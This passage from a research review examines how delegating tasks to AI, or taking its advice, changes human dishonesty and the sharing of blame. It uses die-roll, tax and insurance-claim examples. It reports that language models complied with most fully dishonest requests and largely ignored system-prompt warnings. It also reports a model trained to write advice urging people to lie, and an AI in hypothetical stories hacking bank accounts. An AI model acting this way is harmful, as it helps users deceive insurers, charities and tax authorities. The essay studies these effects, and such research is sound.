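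To predict whom receivers would punish, Bartling and Fischbacher defined a player's responsibility as their share of the increase in the probability of the unfair outcome. Suppose receivers expect 30 percent of games to end unfairly, and expect B to choose the unfair split 40 percent of the time. By delegating, A raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.4. If B then chooses the unfair split, B raises it from 0.4 to 1:

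A's share = (0.4 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.14

B's share = (1 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.86

This measure explained 42 percent of the variation in punishment. A measure of how unkind each player's intentions were explained 29 percent, and one based only on how unequal the outcome was explained 21 percent.

The same arithmetic suggests that the user bears all the blame when a tool always complies. If observers expect an assistant to write any claim it receives, asking for a false claim makes one certain, and the user's share is 100 percent. Suppose instead that observers expect the assistant to decline half of such requests, and that the chance of a false claim is 10 percent before the user asks. Asking raises the chance from 0.1 to 0.5, and the assistant's compliance raises it to 1, so the user's share is 0.4/0.9, or about 44 percent. This would fit the lower ratings of commanders whose agents could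 disobey.

That calculation assumes the assistant can bear responsibility, as player B could. In another version of the experiment, A could delegate only to a die, which had a 40 percent chance of landing on the unfair split. Receivers took 2.98 points from A when the die landed on the unfair split, compared with 4.64 when A chose it directly. Delegating to the die spared A some punishment, but much less than delegating to a person. It is an open question whether observers treat an AI assistant more like the die or like player B.

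Having someone else merely deliver a decision may do little to protect the decision maker from blame. In *Shifting Blame*, Garofalo and Rott ran a similar experiment in which a spokesperson could announce the split, and receivers punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson. An assistant that writes a claim around the user's own figure is closer to a spokesperson than to player B. But Bartling and Fischbacher also describe an experiment by Coffman in which a player could take all the money from an intermediary, who then had nothing to share with the recipient. An observer punished this player less than one who simply kept the money, so an intermediary who has no choice can still reduce the blame on the decision maker.

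### Why indirect harm looks less bad

People blame a principal less partly because they can't be sure what the principal knew or intended. In 2005 the drug company Merck sold two cancer drugs to a smaller firm, Ovation, whose price increase raised some patients' monthly costs from $160 to $1,100. *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment based on the case. Some participants read about a company that raised the price of a pill from $3 to $9. Others read about a company that sold the rights to a smaller firm, which raised the price to $15. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated the original company's conduct as more unethical when it raised the price itself (6.85) than when it sold the rights (5.05), although patients paid more after the sale. People who read and compared both versions judged the sale to be worse.

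The researchers then set the final price at $9 in every version and told some of 518 participants more about what the company knew. The average ratings were:

- 7.45 when the company raised the price itself
- 5.85 when it sold the rights
- 6.35 when it sold the rights knowing that the buyer would raise the price
- 6.62 when it paid another firm to sell the drug at the higher price under a contract

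Uncertainty about knowledge and control therefore seems to explain only part of the leniency. Paharia and colleagues suggest that people may treat blame as a fixed quantity, so any second party takes some of it from the first. A separate group of 43 people, who compared all four versions, did not distinguish between direct and indirect harm when the company clearly had knowledge or control.

People were also less lenient if they first considered a bad motive. In a further experiment, participants gave the company an average rating of 5.42 if they read before rating it that it might have sold the rights to avoid bad press, and 4.40 if they read this afterwards. An assistant could prompt a similar comparison by pointing out that asking for a false figure is no different from typing it. But these participants were judging a company, and people may find it harder to reason this way about themselves.

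Only one of the experiments asked about participants' own choices. Participants were slightly more willing to have their house cleaned through an agency for $6.50 an hour than to hire a cleaner directly for $7, although both rates were below the minimum wage. The difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06), and nobody hired a cleaner. When participants saw both options together, they preferred the direct one.

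Paharia and colleagues also cite the version of Milgram's experiment in which someone else worked the switches. The participants were still taking orders, so we can learn little from it about people who give orders.

### Moral wiggle room

People can also avoid guilt over a selfish choice by not finding out how it affects someone else. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) let participants choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger or $5 for each. When participants could see both amounts, 74 percent chose the fair option. In another version, participants saw only their own amounts, $6 or $5, and a coin flip had decided which option gave the stranger $5 and which gave $1. They could click a button to find out for free, but 44 percent chose without clicking. Among participants whose $6 option gave the stranger $1, only 37 percent chose the fair option.

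Some participants who stayed ignorant may only have wanted to avoid an extra click. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, had participants open one of two folders, so that staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. They also arranged the payments so that even the experimenters didn't know who had chosen what. The share of fair choices still fell from 78 percent to 22 percent. The study was small, and only half of its 54 students made decisions.

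Later work has confirmed the basic result. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, combined 14 studies and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45 percent) avoided the information, with rates from 16 to 73 percent in individual studies. *Ignorance by Choice*, a meta-analysis of a wider set of experiments, estimates that the chance to stay ignorant reduces altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points. Not all of this avoidance is deliberate, and Grossman and Hua note that inattention may explain much of it. In one experiment they describe, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they were shown the information by default. An assistant that mentions the harm to the insurer without being asked changes the default in the same way.

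The user with the stolen laptop already knows what it was worth, so they can't avoid learning that, but they can still leave the request vague. If they write "Make the claim as strong as you can," the assistant might put down $1,400 without the user asking for that figure. An assistant that asks "What did you pay for it?" would remove that vagueness.

### Escaping blame and escaping one's own judgement

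A vague request can protect the user by making it harder for the insurer to prove that they meant to lie, and by letting them avoid admitting it to themselves. Chakroff, Thomas and colleagues (2015) draw this distinction for indirect speech, which can reduce a speaker's public accountability but may also preserve their view of themselves as a moral person. A user may worry only about getting caught, or may dislike being someone who lies even when certain that nobody will ever check the claim.

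Fear of blame clearly mattered in the delegation experiment, where the power to punish more than tripled the rate of delegation. It might also explain an odd result from Caspar and colleagues. Agents who chose freely gave an average of 29 shocks out of 60 in the first experiment, where the victim knew who had decided, and 36 in the second, where she could not tell. The researchers suggest, after seeing the results, that these agents were hiding behind the commander. The agents still rated their responsibility at 83 percent, so hiding from the victim does not seem to have stopped them from feeling responsible.

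There is also some evidence that people want to avoid judging themselves. Participants in Larson and Capra's experiment took advantage of ignorance even though nobody could identify them. In the delegation experiment, 6 of 35 players handed over the choice when receivers could not punish anyone, even though B might then choose the fair split and cost them money. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that delegating spared them the discomfort of making the selfish choice themselves. Six is a small number, though, and some of them may not have minded who decided.

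An assistant's objection might affect either motive. It leaves a written record of the warning, which would make it harder to tell the insurer that the false figure was an honest mistake. It also confronts the user with a description of what they are doing, even if nobody else reads the conversation. Researchers could separate these effects by telling some users that the conversation will be deleted and others that the insurer may see it. If the objection makes users more honest only when the insurer may see it, they are probably worried about blame. If it works just as well when users expect the conversation to be deleted, it more likely changed how they judge themselves.

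## Handing a dishonest task to a machine

Köbis and colleagues ran 13 experiments, using the die-roll task and a tax game, to test whether people request more cheating when a machine will do it for them and whether machines comply more readily than humans. The experiments had more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

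### Rules, training data and a goal dial

In the first study, 597 Americans did the die-roll task. The die appeared on their screens, so the researchers could tell exactly who had lied, which tends to make people more honest. One group reported the rolls themselves. Everyone else had to let a simple computer program report for them, and the researchers varied how they instructed it:

| Method | What participants did | Honest participants |
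|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll themselves | about 95% |
| Explicit rules | Told the program what to report for each of the six possible rolls | about 75% |
| Training data | Chose whether the program would learn from honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest reports | about 50% |
| Goal dial | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

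In a second study, 801 people could choose between reporting the rolls themselves and delegating. Those who delegated were about as honest as the people who had to delegate in the first study. About half delegated whichever method was offered, though the researchers had expected the vaguer methods to attract more people. So people don't seem to have sought out the dial as cover for cheating, although most of those who used it cheated.

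The 15 percent figure is close to what chance would produce. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been honest about 14 percent of the time. But random settings would also have put only about 14 percent of people at the "maximize profit" end. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, between a third and a half of those who cheated chose that end, which is at least 28 percent of everyone who used the dial. The main results also held when the researchers compared the amounts reported. Still, some people who chose a middle position may have been avoiding the extremes rather than deciding to lie.

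### Why vague instructions might encourage cheating

Köbis and colleagues attribute these results to the moral burden of asking for a lie. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can ask for more money and leave the program to work out how to get it. This gives the person moral wiggle room, because they can deny having asked for a lie. The researchers cite the US Federal Trade Commission's action against Rytr, a company whose writing tool turned users' vague guidance into reviews with specific false claims.

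A follow-up led by Neele Engelmann supports part of this explanation. In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview with two of the researchers, Köbis says that people misused the dial less when its label read "maximize cheating" instead of "maximize profit". Explaining how the system worked made no difference. The new label removed the polite description, which should reduce cheating if people cheat more because they don't have to name the lie. But participants could also infer from the label that the experimenters regarded the setting as cheating, so they may have worried about how they looked. An assistant that calls the $1,400 laptop valuation false removes the polite description in much the same way.

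Honesty fell from 95 to 75 percent among people who wrote explicit rules. Vagueness can't explain this drop, which the researchers had not expected, because these people had to spell out the lie. Perhaps lying is easier when something else delivers the lie, or perhaps participants found it easier to write one set of rules than to misreport roll after roll with the true number in front of them. Delegation may also change choices that don't involve lying. RC Trust's *when cooperation is handed to an algorithm* describes experiments by Terrucha and Köbis in which delegating seemed to shift people's decisions in games about sharing and cooperation, even though they kept full control of the instructions.

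The first two studies also had no human agents. They compared delegating to a machine with acting alone, so they can't show whether people would have asked another person to cheat just as often.

### Requests in plain language

The third study made that comparison with the kind of instructions people give chatbots. Each of 390 participants reported ten rolls, wrote instructions for a human agent and wrote instructions for a chatbot, in random order. They first watched short videos showing how each agent would carry out honest, partly dishonest and fully dishonest instructions. Afterwards they said what they had wanted the agent to report for each roll.

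Participants reported that 25 percent of their instructions asked for some cheating, about the same as with explicit rules. Independent raters who read the instructions put the share at 40 percent. Participants did not ask the chatbot for significantly more cheating than they asked of the human agent (p = 0.12), and the raters saw no difference either.

The fourth study used a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay a 35 percent tax on the amount declared, which went to the Red Cross. Someone who earned $2 and declared all of it kept $1.30, while someone who declared nothing kept the full $2. On average, the 695 participants wanted the human agent to declare 85.0 percent of their income and the machine to declare 82.9 percent. The difference was statistically significant but small, and raters could not detect it in the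 written instructions.

These participants could have been as vague as they liked, yet far fewer of them cheated than with the dial. People who type requests to an AI assistant are in much the same position, so the figure of 15 percent honesty is a poor guide to how they behave. The dial may have made cheating easier by supplying a respectable phrase for it, whereas people who write their own instructions have to find the words. However, each participant wrote to both a human and a machine, and some may have wanted to appear consistent, which would hide a difference in how people instruct the two.

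A later experiment suggests that the choice of agent does matter when the instructions are vague. Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, had 600 people tell either a human or an AI agent how strongly to prioritise profit over accuracy in reporting die rolls, where cheating could cost a charity money. People made more unethical requests of the AI, and delegating to it did more harm to the charity. But they may have felt just as responsible when using the AI, and asked a human for less cheating only because they expected the human to refuse or think badly of them.

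### How human agents and language models responded

To see how agents would respond to such requests, Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions from the die-roll task to 975 new participants and to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The human agents could earn 5 cents for each roll they reported as the principal wanted, up to 50 cents. Nearly all the agents followed honest instructions. When principals wanted the maximum payment regardless of the rolls, 42 percent of the human agents complied, compared with 93 percent of the machine agents. In the tax game, the figures were 26 and 61 percent.

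Differences in how principals wrote to the two kinds of agent don't explain this gap. The researchers also gave human agents the instructions meant for machines, and machines the instructions meant for humans, without saying whom the instructions were meant for. The results were similar.

However, Köbis and colleagues report that when principals in the tax task wanted to declare no income, human and machine agents were equally likely to declare all of it anyway, at 35 percent each. A further 39 percent of the human agents declared part of the income, compared with 4 percent of the machine agents. Some of the people who declared part may have been reluctant to cheat outright. Others may have been trying to do what the principal wanted, since their bonus depended on guessing it correctly, but guessed wrong.

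The researchers then tested whether added warnings would make models refuse. They used GPT-4, its successor GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3. Without a warning, Llama complied with 79 percent of the fully dishonest requests in the die-roll task and the other three models with 98 percent. The researchers tried three warnings:

- a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity
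- a specific reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest
- an outright ban on misreporting die rolls "under any circumstances"

The researchers placed each warning either in the system prompt, where a developer sets a model's general behaviour, or at the end of the user's request. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating under all six combinations of warning and placement. The three newer models still complied with most requests to cheat unless the ban appeared at the end of the user's request. In the tax game, placing the other warnings there also worked for most models, but not for Llama.

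A user who wants to cheat has no reason to add such a ban. A developer could add one automatically, but would need to write a separate ban for every kind of dishonest task, which Köbis and colleagues consider impractical. The researchers also tested the warnings only on the models, by adding them to instructions that participants had already written, so the results don't show whether a user who read the same warning would reconsider.

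These compliance rates are also out of date, since they come from 2023 and 2024 models and current assistants may treat the same requests quite differently. Newer models don't necessarily refuse more, though. In the study, the warnings had less effect on the newer models than on GPT-4. The researchers suggest that developers may have trained the newer models more heavily to please users, which would make this behavior related to sycophancy. In the 2026 experiment by Purcell and colleagues, which used three language models as agents, the AI agents still did more harm than human agents, partly because of what people asked them to do.

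The results about people in the first two studies depend less on particular models, because participants instructed simple programs that followed their instructions. But users who have since become used to assistants that refuse might behave differently. None of the principals in the die-roll study encountered a refusal, because they wrote their instructions before the agents received them. The study therefore measures how often agents refuse, but not how a refusal affects the person who made the request.

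### Whether people felt less responsible

In *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan, one of the study's lead researchers, compares delegating to a machine to a buffer that lowers one's moral accountability. That is a plausible reading of the results, but the main measure was cheating. At the end of the first study, participants rated on seven-point scales how responsible they felt for their choices, how guilty they felt about the bonus and how much they feared punishment. The researchers asked about guilt and responsibility again in the later studies. Köbis and colleagues call these measures exploratory and say they found no clear interpretation of the answers.

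The unclear answers don't rule out a loss of responsibility, because group averages would be hard to interpret even if delegation had a strong effect. Suppose honest people rate their guilt at 1 out of 7, people who lie in person rate it at 5, and people who lie through the dial rate it at only 3. With 5 percent of people lying in person and 85 percent lying through the dial, the average ratings would be:

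In person: (0.95 × 1) + (0.05 × 5) = 1.2

Through the dial: (0.15 × 1) + (0.85 × 3) = 2.7

Average guilt would be higher with the dial even though it made lying more comfortable. Comparing only the people who lied would not solve the problem, because the few who lie in person are probably unusual. In a better test, everyone would send the same false report, some directly and some through a machine, and then say how responsible they felt.

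*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a choice that involved no cheating. Participants chose between two real donations, which would pay for either a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A supplements for seven. Depending on their group, they could instead leave the choice to an AI or to another participant. In a study of more than 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, 27.8 percent of those who could delegate to an AI did so, compared with 18.3 percent of those who could delegate to a person.

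People who delegated rated their responsibility about 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale than people who chose for themselves, and the gap was roughly 0.2 points wider when the delegate was an AI. These ratings fit the idea that using machines makes people feel less responsible. But participants chose whether to delegate, so those who already felt less responsible may have been more likely to do so. Those who delegated also gave up the decision entirely, whereas a user who asks for a $1,400 claim has already made that decision.

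The researchers also varied whether the donations were real. People delegated to the AI more often when the donations were real (29.7 percent) than when they were hypothetical (25.9 percent), as one would expect if people wanted to avoid a burden. But they delegated to another person less often when the donations were real (15.9 percent) than when they were hypothetical (20.7 percent), which nobody had predicted. In an earlier study of 800 people, 44 percent of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, and only 19 percent mentioned handing over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, the figures were 4 percent and 44 percent.

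Hüholt and Szech suspect that belief in the AI's competence is partly an excuse. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated its ability to make such decisions 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Participants who could delegate only to a person gave the AI the same rating in both cases. The difference is small, but it suggests people think better of an AI when it can relieve them of a real decision.

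In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman (2025) ran a dictator game with real money, in which one person divided $10 and another had to accept the division. The person dividing the money could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by telling the recipient a payment code. Using ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer, but about 35 percent chose it anyway, and they gave significantly less money than those who didn't.

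Tontrup and Sprigman found that people with more generous inclinations were more likely to involve ChatGPT. This makes it less likely that payments were lower only because selfish people chose to use it, rather than because users felt less responsible. They argue that generous people suffer more when they act selfishly and so have more to gain from sharing the blame. People who assigned ChatGPT more responsibility for the transfer were also more likely to involve it. In a control version, the researchers replaced ChatGPT with an ordinary computer program that followed the same steps, to separate the effect of the AI's apparent responsibility from the effect of using any computer.

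In this experiment, ChatGPT only delivered the money, much as an assistant might write up a figure the user has chosen. People may therefore look for some moral relief even from an AI that makes no decisions. But people can assign responsibility to ChatGPT without feeling less responsible themselves, and they may have blamed it afterward to justify a small payment.

### How observers judge the user

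Observers do not seem to excuse a dishonest request just because it went to a machine. Purcell and colleagues showed 300 people the principals' instructions and let them pay to report them. Reporting cancelled the principal's gain and gave the money to the charity. The more unethical the request, the more often observers reported it, whether it went to a human or an AI. Principals asked the AI for more cheating, so observers reported instructions to the AI more often overall, enough to cancel out the extra harm to the charity. Few users face such scrutiny, since an insurer, for example, normally sees the claim but not the conversation that produced it.

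Observers may be more lenient when a machine does a delegated task badly. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, participants could let either their own score on logic puzzles or an agent's performance determine another player's payment. According to Hüholt and Szech's summary, people whose delegated task went badly were punished less if the agent was a machine rather than a person. But a bad outcome in that experiment could come from poor performance, and nobody had to ask the agent for anything dishonest.

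How much the user spelled out also makes a large difference. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had about 160 people read one of three stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. Participants rated the blame due to the user and to the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100:

| What the user asked for | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
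|---|---|---|
| To make money by hacking bank accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| To make money | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Neither (the AI chose the goal and the method) | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Ratings of who caused the losses followed the same pattern. These results help show whether observers treat an AI more like a die or like a person who can share the blame. When the AI chose the method, they blamed it more than the user. When the user specified the crime, they put most of the blame on the user. In another version, the AI told a person to hack the accounts, and the person did. Participants again blamed the person more than the AI, by 86.5 to 57.2, so the AI's order did little to excuse the person.

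However, the user who only asked for money had an innocent goal, and participants had no reason to suspect otherwise. Köbis and colleagues were interested in people who give vague instructions because they hope the machine will cheat. Observers who suspected this might judge the user much more harshly, but these stories did not test that.

In further experiments, participants sometimes blamed the user less when the story involved more parties. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, blame for a user who had only asked for money fell from 49.7 to 28.2. Adding a developer who had skipped security tests also lowered this user's blame ratings. These results are consistent with Paharia and colleagues' suggestion that people treat blame as a fixed quantity, even though participants rated each party separately.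 Neither change did much to reduce blame for a user who had explicitly asked for the hacking.

Users may also judge themselves more gently than others do. Hüholt and Szech describe a study by Dong and Bocian in which people assigned more responsibility to an AI for their own wrongdoing than for someone else's. A user who typed "make the claim as strong as you can" might therefore sincerely believe that the assistant chose the $1,400 figure.

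## Following advice from a machine

A user who takes advice still has to act, whereas a user who delegates leaves the act to the assistant. If the user with the stolen laptop asks what figure to put on the claim, and the assistant says $1,400 is fine because insurers expect people to round up, the user still has to type the number and send the form. They made the false claim themselves, but they might feel less responsible because they can say the assistant told them to. The advice might instead persuade them that rounding up is normal, in which case they could send the false claim and still feel fully responsible for it.

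### Advice to lie and advice to be honest

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, tested how such advice affects honesty. They had 367 people write advice for someone about to do the die-roll task. Some could earn a bonus if their reader reported honestly, and others if their reader reported a six. The researchers then trained GPT-J, an open-source language model, on these texts to generate more. After screening out incoherent and unclear texts, they kept 80, with 20 honest and 20 dishonest ones each from people and GPT-J. One of GPT-J's dishonest texts describes the task as just a game, with "no harm in being a little bit dishonest".

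Another 1,817 people then did the task for £0.50 per point, though the researchers paid only a randomly chosen 10 percent of them. One group received no advice, and everyone else read a single text first. Half of the groups that received advice learned whether a person or an AI had written it. The other half learned only that either was equally likely. Honest reporting would give an average of 3.5, but the actual averages were:

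| Advice | Source undisclosed | Source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, from a person | 3.93 | 3.88 |
| Honest, from GPT-J | 4.01 | 4.07 |
| Dishonest, from a person | 4.59 | 4.59 |
| Dishonest, from GPT-J | 4.60 | 4.62 |

People who received no advice reported 3.99 on average, so they overclaimed by about 20 percent of the maximum. Those who received GPT-J's advice to lie overclaimed by 44 percent of the maximum. Advice to be honest made no detectable difference, regardless of its source.

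Disclosing the source didn't change behaviour either. Readers who had to guess the source were right 401 times out of 803, no better than chance. But they already knew there was a 50 percent chance that an AI had written the advice. The experiment therefore can't show how people would react if they assumed a person had written it and then learned otherwise.

The researchers also recruited 207 advisers who would earn the same amount as their readers. Of the 20 texts they selected from this group, 16 encouraged lying, so advisers who profit when the reader profits often recommend lying even without a specific reward for it. Of the 20 texts that GPT-J produced after training on such advice, 11 encouraged lying. Average reports among readers of these mixed sets of texts ranged from 4.26 to 4.57.

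GPT-J is an early model, much weaker than current assistants. The participants also read one fixed paragraph that they hadn't asked for and couldn't question. A current assistant can fit its arguments to a user's situation and answer their doubts, so its advice might have more effect in either direction.

### Whether advice made people feel less responsible

After reporting their roll, participants who had read advice divided responsibility between themselves and the adviser, from 0 (fully their own) to 100 (fully the adviser's). Those who knew the source gave an AI adviser 28.3 on average and a human adviser 27.0, not a significant difference. They gave the AI this much responsibility even though the researchers had compared it to predictive text on a smartphone.

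This sharing of responsibility doesn't seem to explain the extra lying. Leib and colleagues report in their appendix that readers who weren't told the source of the advice gave GPT-J about the same share of the responsibility after advice to lie (26.4) as after advice to be honest (24.0). The share people gave their adviser also didn't predict how high a number they reported. They reported higher numbers if they thought lying was common or justifiable, and advice to lie seems to have encouraged both beliefs. Without advice, people rated overreporting 29 out of 100 for how justifiable it was and 66 for how common. After advice to lie from GPT-J, with the source not disclosed, the ratings were 41 and 75.

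Participants gave all these ratings after the task, so some may have adjusted their beliefs to suit what they had just done. People in the group without advice didn't answer the question about sharing responsibility with an adviser, so the experiment can't show whether people who take advice feel less responsible than people who act alone.

Advice to lie may have made lying more comfortable. On a scale from 0 to 100, guilt averaged 8.2 without advice and 11.2 after advice to lie, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Guilt was about a third higher while overclaiming more than doubled, so the advice may have reduced the guilt people felt about each lie. But the averages include honest people, and those who lied only because of the advice may never have felt very guilty about such things. Guilt was lowest, at 4.1, after advice to be honest, although those participants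 overclaimed about as much as people without advice.

### Why advice to be honest had no effect

One explanation for the asymmetry is that people often break rules for profit when they can justify it, and advice to lie gives them a justification. Advice to be honest offers nothing similar to someone who is tempted. However, the texts that advised lying also included arguments, such as that nobody could check the number and that nobody would be harmed, and some readers may have found these convincing.

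To separate the effect of having an excuse from the effect of the arguments, researchers could show every participant the same two texts, one encouraging honesty and one encouraging lying, and then flip a coin to decide which counts as that participant's official advice. If participants officially advised to lie still lied more than the others, they would probably be using the advice as an excuse, since everyone would have read the same arguments.

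Advice to be honest may also fail because it repeats a norm that people already know. Participants who received no advice rated the appropriateness of overreporting at only 25 out of 100, so most presumably already knew it was wrong. *No influence of simple moral awareness cues on cheating behaviour* (Huynh, Stratmann and Rilke, 2024) fits this explanation. In its online experiment with 551 people, simple cues meant to make participants think about morality did not change how much they cheated.

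If this explanation is correct, moral advice should work better when people are unsure what is right. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) describes an experiment by Krügel and colleagues in which participants received ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Most agreed with the advice, whichever side it took. But they were judging a hypothetical case and had no money to lose by agreeing. A better test would involve a rule that people don't know and would profit from breaking. For example, the user with the stolen laptop may not know whether the policy covers the price of a new laptop or only the value of the old one. An assistant that explained this would give the user new information as well as a reason to be honest.

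Participants may also have had little room to become more honest. The average report without advice was only 0.49 above the honest average, so advice to be honest could have lowered it by at most that much. Advice to lie raised it by about 0.61, or 30 percent of the possible increase of 2.01. If advice to be honest had also achieved 30 percent of its possible effect, it would have lowered the average by about 0.15. Across the four groups that received advice to be honest, the average was 0.02 lower than without advice, with a rough 95 percent interval from a drop of 0.24 to a rise of 0.21. That interval includes a drop of 0.15, so the experiment can't rule out that advice to be honest was proportionally as effective as advice to lie. Researchers could check this by repeating the experiment in a setting where most people cheat, as they did with the goal dial.

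Some of the advice to be honest was also poor. One GPT-J text included the statement that nobody would see readers' numbers if they cheated, and a human adviser mentioned that there was no penalty for a false report. Other texts included the claim that the computer knew what the reader had rolled, which readers could tell was untrue because they rolled the die in private. Better advice might have had more effect, even on people who already knew the norm.

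### Robots that urged people to be honest

Experiments with robot advisers provide another test, in a setting where people cheated more. Kim, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Robots as Moral Advisors*, analysed reports from 199 American online workers who each rolled a virtual die. Rolls of 1 to 5 paid between 10 and 90 cents, and a 6 paid nothing. The researchers told participants that each of them shared a pot of 90 cents with the next participant, so claiming more would leave that person with less.

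A small humanlike robot called NAO explained the task on video. It then gave three of the four groups a sentence of moral advice. If everyone had been honest, about 17 percent of each group would have reported the best-paid number.

| Advice from the robot | Participants who reported the best-paid number |
|---|---|
| None | 18 of 51 (35%) |
| Cheating is morally wrong | 20 of 53 (38%) |
| Cheating will make you a cheater | 23 of 48 (48%) |
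| A good member of the community would not cheat others | 20 of 47 (43%) |

None of the three kinds of advice made a significant difference. People without advice reported the number that paid the most about twice as often as chance would predict, so there was plenty of cheating to prevent. This is some evidence against the idea that honest advice fails only because people have little room to improve. But the groups were small. For the advice that cheating is morally wrong, a rough 95 percent interval for the change in the share of people reporting that number runs from a drop of 16 percentage points to a rise of 21. A drop of 16 points would have removed most of the cheating.

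The comparison group had also heard a kind of moral advice, because the robot's instructions warned everyone that cheating would leave less money for the next participant. The experiment therefore tested whether a second message about cheating has any effect beyond the first, and it may underestimate the effect of a single message.

Earlier research on messages from people suggested that "Don't be a cheater" discourages cheating more effectively than "Don't cheat", because it threatens people's view of themselves. In the robot experiment, participants cheated most after advice that used the word "cheater". The difference could easily be due to chance, though Kim and colleagues suggest that such a warning may backfire when it comes from a robot.

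*Can robot advisers encourage honesty?* (Kim, Wen and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies of the same kinds of advice. The researchers again found no evidence that the advice deterred cheating, even when they introduced the robot as capable of moral judgement. Participants who thought the robot was more capable of moral judgement were more likely to cheat. The researchers attribute this to reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be limiting one's freedom. That is plausible, but the result is a correlation, and the same people might have cheated without the robot's advice.

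In these experiments, participants received general advice before they reported a number. An assistant that objects to a $1,400 claim, by contrast, responds to something the user has just proposed. The user may find a specific objection harder to ignore than a general reminder, but may also resent it more. The failure of general advice is therefore only indirect evidence about how well pushback works.

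### How observers treat people who follow advice

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra used real money to test whether people judge someone less harshly when that person has followed bad advice. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a programme that offsets carbon emissions. Some first read selfish or generous advice, written by a person or by GPT-4. A separate group of 633 Americans then judged every combination of advice and choice. The judges could spend up to 20 of their own points on each case, and each point took three from the person who had made the choice.

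To punish a selfish choice, the judges spent an average of:

- 5.41 points when the person had received no advice
- 4.34 points when the person had followed selfish advice
- 6.12 points when the person had ignored generous advice

Following selfish advice therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth, which saved the person roughly 3 points (13 pence). It made almost no difference whether the selfish advice came from GPT-4 (4.33) or a person (4.35). The researchers had expected those who followed human advice to be punished less, because people tend to think an AI has no intentions of its own and so deserves less of the blame.

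As expected, judges held AI advisers slightly less responsible than human advisers. When someone had followed selfish advice, the judges assigned 35.7 percent of the responsibility to an AI adviser and 37.8 percent to a human one. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.036), but the source of the advice explained only about 0.2 percent of the variation in the ratings. For generous choices, the difference was 2.6 percentage points, and the source explained about 0.4 percent of the variation. Leib and colleagues describe these results as exploratory.

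Across all the cases with advice, the judges gave advisers an average of 26.9 percent of the responsibility. Participants in the die-roll experiment gave their own advisers almost the same share, 27.6 percent. There is no sign that people blame an adviser more when judging themselves, although the two tasks were quite different.

A study of driving found much larger shifts in responsibility. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, had 746 people read about a driver whose car had an AI warning system. The system was either active or inactive, and the driver either crashed or avoided a crash. Participants rated how responsible the driver and the AI were on separate scales from −100 to 100. In the crash stories, an active AI lowered the driver's rating by 28 points and raised the AI's by 47. By the usual conventions, these are medium and large effects (Cohen's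 d = 0.54 and 0.95).

The driver's rating fell by 14 percent of the whole scale, whereas the difference between human and AI advisers in the punishment study was about 2 percent of the scale. But Longin and colleagues compared active assistance with no assistance, while the punishment study compared an AI adviser with a human one. Both sets of results could be right if observers excuse people somewhat for having had an adviser and care little about whether it was a human or an AI.

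Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with an AI but not with an ordinary tool. In a follow-up with 194 people, they left out any mention of AI, and the warning system's responsibility rating did not rise when it was active. But the driver's rating still fell by 17 points. This drop was not significant in their main statistical model, yet the 95 percent interval they give for it runs from about 6 to 29 points. Having any kind of warning system may therefore reduce the blame a driver receives. Observers may also be less willing to excuse the user who inflates a claim, because that user wants the money, whereas the drivers in these stories didn't want to crash.

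In the punishment study, it mattered much more whether people had followed the advice than who had given it. When someone was selfish on an AI's advice, judges assigned that person about 64 percent of the responsibility. When someone was selfish after the AI had advised generosity, they assigned 83 percent. The judges may partly have been reacting to the ignoring of advice itself, since they also punished generous people slightly more for ignoring selfish advice. Even so, an insurer who learned that a user had sent the $1,400 claim against the assistant's advice would probably hold the user more responsible. But the user may feel no more responsible than if the assistant had given no advice.

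## When the assistant questions or disagrees

Pushback might work better than general advice to be honest, which Leib and colleagues tested. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest relevant experiments, which compared chatbots that approved of a user's conduct with chatbots that disapproved of it.

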